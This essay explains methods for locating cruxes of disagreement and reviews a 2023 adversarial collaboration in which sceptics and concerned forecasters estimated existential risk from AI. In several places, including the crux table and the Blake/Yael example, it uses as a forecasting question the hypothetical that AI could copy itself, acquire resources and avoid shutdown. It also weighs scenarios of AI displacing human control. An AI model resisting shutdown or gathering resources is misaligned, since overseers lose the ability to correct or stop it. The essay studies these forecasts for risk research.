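The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that taught reasoning skills, popularised *double crux*, a method two people can use to find the premise behind their disagreement. Suppose Ann thinks hardly anyone will use the tram and Ben thinks many people will. They first make the disagreement precise, perhaps by asking whether the line will carry 5,000 passengers a day in its second year. Each then lists their reasons and looks for a crux, which is a reason that would change their mind if it were false. Ann would change her mind if a ticket cost £1, and Ben would change his if it cost £4. They also disagree about what the price will be, so they can stop arguing about passengers and ask the operator. If they couldn't check the price, they would treat it as a new disagreement and look for a crux behind that one.

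Some disagreements have no double crux. Ann's view might depend on the price and Ben's on how fast the town will grow. Each could then win the argument about their own crux without changing the other's mind. The method also finds only premises that the two people disagree about. If Ann and Ben both wrongly assume that the tram will run at night, they have no reason to question it. A forecaster who wants to uncover hidden assumptions therefore needs an opponent who shares as few of them as possible.

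A map of hypotheses can include premises that nobody disputes, but only if someone has thought of them. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew one for AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Its boxes contain hypotheses, such as that advanced AI will behave like an agent with goals, and arrows connect them to the conclusions they support. A box with arrows to several conclusions is a shared assumption, like a row with many crosses in the premise table. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project later developed the map into a model designed to hold probabilities.

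*Conditional trees* add an order to the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute uses them to look for the most informative questions about AI risk. An expert names an event that would change their estimate, then names further events that would matter if the first one happened, or if it didn't. Forecasters give a probability for each branch.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that tests will reveal a dangerous ability in AI by 2030. If they do, governments are as likely as not to require licences, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% with licences and 30% without. If the tests reveal nothing, the risk is 5%. The overall risk is

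0.4 × (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30%) + 0.6 × 5% = 11%.

The tree shows how much licences would matter once the tests had found something. A list of separate cruxes doesn't contain that information.

### Measuring a crux

The answers to most questions would change a person's estimate a little rather than reverse it, so *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses two measures of how good a crux is.

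The *value of information* is how much someone expects an answer to change their own estimate. Call their present estimate of the risk u, and the chance that the crux happens c. Their estimate will be u₁ if it happens and u₀ if it doesn't. The measure uses a standard distance between a new probability p and an old one q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

K(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

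The value of information is the average distance the person expects to move:

value of information = c × K(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × K(u₀, u)

In the institute's example, someone puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the calculation is

0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127.

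Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to this person, so the crux is worth about 5% of the maximum. That percentage makes the crux seem weaker than it is, because the logarithmic measure gives extra weight to reaching certainty. The crux would move the estimate by 7.5 percentage points on average, while learning the outcome would move it by 37.5, only five times as far.

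The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one, and here they do: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. One sceptic in the institute's study had a forecast that broke this rule. The sceptic saw about a 50% chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards, then realised that it must already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

A question has no value of information if neither answer would change the estimate. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a participant put the risk at 3% and would have kept it there even if AI had been behind most of the costliest cyberattacks and a security breach had killed or injured a hundred people.

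The *value of discrimination* is how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. If their estimates are a and b, their disagreement is

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a),

and the value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement afterwards:

value of discrimination = D(a, b) − [c × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − c) × D(a₀, b₀)]

The two people usually disagree about c as well, so Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of both people's odds as a compromise. A positive result means that the answer should bring the two people closer together, and a negative result means that it should drive them further apart.

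In an extreme example, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and at less than 1% if it didn't. But Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance, and Bob gives it 44%. Waiting to see whether it happens would remove about 99% of their disagreement.

That works only because Alice and Bob disagree about how likely the explosion is. When two people give a crux the same probability, the value of discrimination can't be positive. Each person's two possible estimates after learning the answer average out to their present one, so the gap between the two people can't shrink on average. A good shared crux must therefore be something they disagree about, as in double crux.

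### Eight weeks of structured argument

An *adversarial collaboration* is a joint project between opponents, who try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

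The institute chose people who disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, who had put the risk below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Most of these came through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the effective altruism community.

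The participants read background material, argued on a forum, and met an opponent for a one-to-one video call every two weeks. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers narrowed these down to 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
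|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median risk estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate did not cause all of this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and regulators were starting to respond. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

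The definition of catastrophe accounts for some of the gap, but not most of it. A commenter on the institute's summary roughly agreed with the concerned group about extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%.

### Which questions would have mattered

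The table shows seven of the questions about events by 2030. Value of information and value of discrimination are percentages of the maximum possible, and all figures are medians.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Information, sceptics | Information, concerned | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% | 5.35% |
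| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.00% | 2.04% | 2.11% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% | 0.57% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year | 10% | 25% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| AI solves a famous problem in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.00% | 0.29% | −1.64% |
| The US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 15% | 65% | 0.01% | 0.40% | −7.10% |
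| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.00% | 2.43% | −10.33% |

The best shared crux was whether METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
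|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk estimate if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is 22%, and the crux would remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement on the logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a fall in the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, so the expected improvement is closer to one point. Blake's estimate would hardly change either way. Nearly all the convergence comes from Yael becoming less worried if the evaluators find nothing. If they do find the abilities, the two will disagree more than before.

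Some pairs had much better cruxes. The same question would remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic who gave it a 1% chance, and Riley, a concerned participant who gave it 55%. Pairing people who disagree most about whether an event will happen by 2030 may work better than looking for one question that works for everyone.

The negative scores need careful reading because they depend partly on the probability assigned to the event. Riley put the risk at 30% and would lower it to 15% if three of five prominent safety researchers, including Soares and Ngo, halved their estimates. Otherwise, Riley would raise it to 33.8%. Claire, a sceptic, would not change her estimate either way, but she gave this event a 1% chance, compared with Riley's 20%. At the compromise probability of about 5%, Riley would probably end up raising the estimate, so the expected gap widens.

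The measure also predicts a wider gap after any good news that the concerned participants think more likely than the sceptics do, such as new AI policies. After bad news that the sceptics doubt will happen, it predicts a narrower gap. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that two people would draw opposite conclusions from the event.

The participants did draw opposite conclusions on one forecasting question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. For the concerned group this was the most informative question, worth 9% of the maximum. But across both groups, ten people said such growth would make them more worried about AI, eight said less, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was on its way. The participants disagreed as much about what explosive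 growth would mean as about whether it would happen, the focus of much of the public debate.

### When the crux is other people's opinions

For each group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if three of the five safety researchers halved their estimates. The median sceptic would raise theirs from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5%. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about safety researchers said the answer wouldn't affect their estimates.

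Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants were more likely treating a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of convincing new evidence than simply deferring to their peers. That would be reasonable, but it leaves nobody with anything to investigate now. The concerned participants who answered all said they would lower their estimates if the researchers did, so anyone who pools their forecasts in 2030 could have far fewer independent judgments than respondents.

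### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, AI halving the population, and AI making the typical person's life very unhappy.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
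| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

The similar totals are weak evidence that the groups agree about AI. The concerned participants thought nearly all the danger would come this century, while the sceptics thought most of it would come later. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies would hold back some powerful systems.

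A crux of the disagreement about this century would therefore be how quickly AI turns mental ability into power over the world. The forecasts for 2030 covered only the beginning of that process.

### Trust in long arguments

Some of the disagreement was about how to reason, not about AI. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Three of them named the long chain of events needed for extinction as their main disagreement. The concerned participants gave more weight to theory because they thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new.

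Both sides used the same form of argument. The sceptics said that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned participants said that many things must go right for it to survive. One participant called these two styles "default-success" and "default-failure". Soares had made the same objection to Carlsmith's premises. It is hard to think of an event by 2030 that would show which default is right.

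In a premise table for AI risk, "theoretical arguments can predict unprecedented events" would have a cross in almost every column. Someone who rejects this premise has a reason to discount most of the arguments at once. Another theoretical argument won't persuade them, but a demonstration might. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found the abilities described in the METR question.

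80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which draws on an interview with Karger, describes other general differences. The sceptics tended to expect gradual change and to see the world as resilient. The groups also disagreed about how well humanity could coordinate to regulate AI.

### Why so few people moved

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the lack of movement. At the end of the project, each side could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms as the other side used. This is a modest test, since someone can summarise an argument without seeing why it persuades anybody, but it does show that the sceptics had heard the case for worrying.

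The disagreement limits how far people can expect their estimates to move. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, or more than a 0.5% chance of reaching 20%. Nearly all sceptics will therefore expect to remain sceptics, whatever question anyone asks them. Rosenberg and colleagues add that if a single question could remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The example of Alice and Bob shows that this isn't always true, but it requires them to disagree enormously about an event only a few years away.

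This limit can't explain why the concerned participants expected to change their estimates so little. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that evaluators would find the dangerous abilities, but would lower their estimate only from 25% to about 23% if the evaluators found none by the end of 2030. Perhaps seven years of reassuring results is too short a time to learn much about 2100.

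The cruxes may also have been poor, or the answers too noisy to show how good they were. Each group had only 11 people, and many of the rankings could easily have changed with different participants. Participants gave most of their forecasts in ten minutes. When the concerned group first considered two AI disasters of increasing size, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%, so the disasters now lowered their estimate of the risk instead of raising it. People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would have little effect on their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of political attention to AI.

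The institute also never asked how the cruxes were correlated, or what participants would think if several events happened together. This makes the 5% figure hard to interpret. Suppose someone has ten cruxes, each worth 5% of the maximum value of information. Learning all ten answers may be worth little more than 5% if the cruxes are signs of the same development, but it is worth at least 50% if the answers are independent. A conditional tree could have shown which case was closer to the truth, at least for a few of the questions.

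The remaining explanation is deep differences in worldview, which best fits the participants' remarks and their trust in different peers. It is also the hardest to test, because almost any disagreement that survives a debate can be attributed to worldview. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann that helps make this explanation more precise. If rational people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates and rationality are common knowledge, their estimates must be equal. People who keep disagreeing must therefore have started with different priors, doubt each other's reasoning or honesty, or have made a mistake. The sceptics and the concerned participants plainly had different starting points and didn't much trust each other's reasoning.

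They also had little new evidence to respond to. People can learn what their opponents think from two months of argument, but not what AI will do in 2050, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were all stubborn. When the study was published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), its subtitle referred to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration. The earlier report's subtitle had also mentioned its "potential".

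### How other adversaries rated the experience

Scientists who run experiments with their opponents don't often give up their theories either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars from 13 projects about the experience. About 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained their opponent hadn't changed enough.

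Most participants still thought the work was better than their other research. Serious conflicts were rare, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those had reservations. The usual result was a clearer idea of when each theory holds. The participants recommended choosing opponents carefully, using a neutral arbiter, and writing down predictions before seeing any data.

These answers probably make the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that had produced or nearly produced a paper. Tetlock, who also worked on the AI study, has long promoted such collaborations. The scholars could also test their disagreements with an experiment, which the AI forecasters could not do. Some of the scholars said that each side had turned out to be right under different conditions, but the AI forecasters will see only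 one outcome.

### The first crux to resolve

One of the questions for 2030 already has an answer. It asked whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open problem from David Hilbert's list, or a Millennium Prize Problem. "Responsible" meant that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI. In the autumn of 2026, people used AI to solve two of the Millennium Prize Problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reports that the mathematicians Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof. Under the rules, a panel decides the answer, but a "no" would be hard to justify.

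In 2023 the sceptics' median forecast for an AI solving one of the hardest problems in mathematics was 20%, and the concerned group's was 10%. By their own forecasts, whether this happens should hardly affect the dispute. The median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned participant expected to put it at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, and so would be slightly less worried if an AI succeeded. These were ten-minute forecasts, and people's real reactions may be stronger.

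The most informative questions will take longer to resolve. The one about superforecasters requires a new survey in 2030, and the concerned group's favourite depends on whether safety researchers have changed their minds by then.

The mathematics question scored badly as a crux because neither group thought it had much to do with the danger. But both groups thought the event unlikely, and it happened more than three years before the deadline. One surprise proves little, though it fits the pattern of forecasters underestimating AI progress. If the two groups shared a mistaken belief about how fast AI would improve, a search for cruxes was unlikely to reveal it, because the method is designed to find questions that divide people. To find a shared assumption, forecasters also need to track the questions on which everyone agreed and was wrong.
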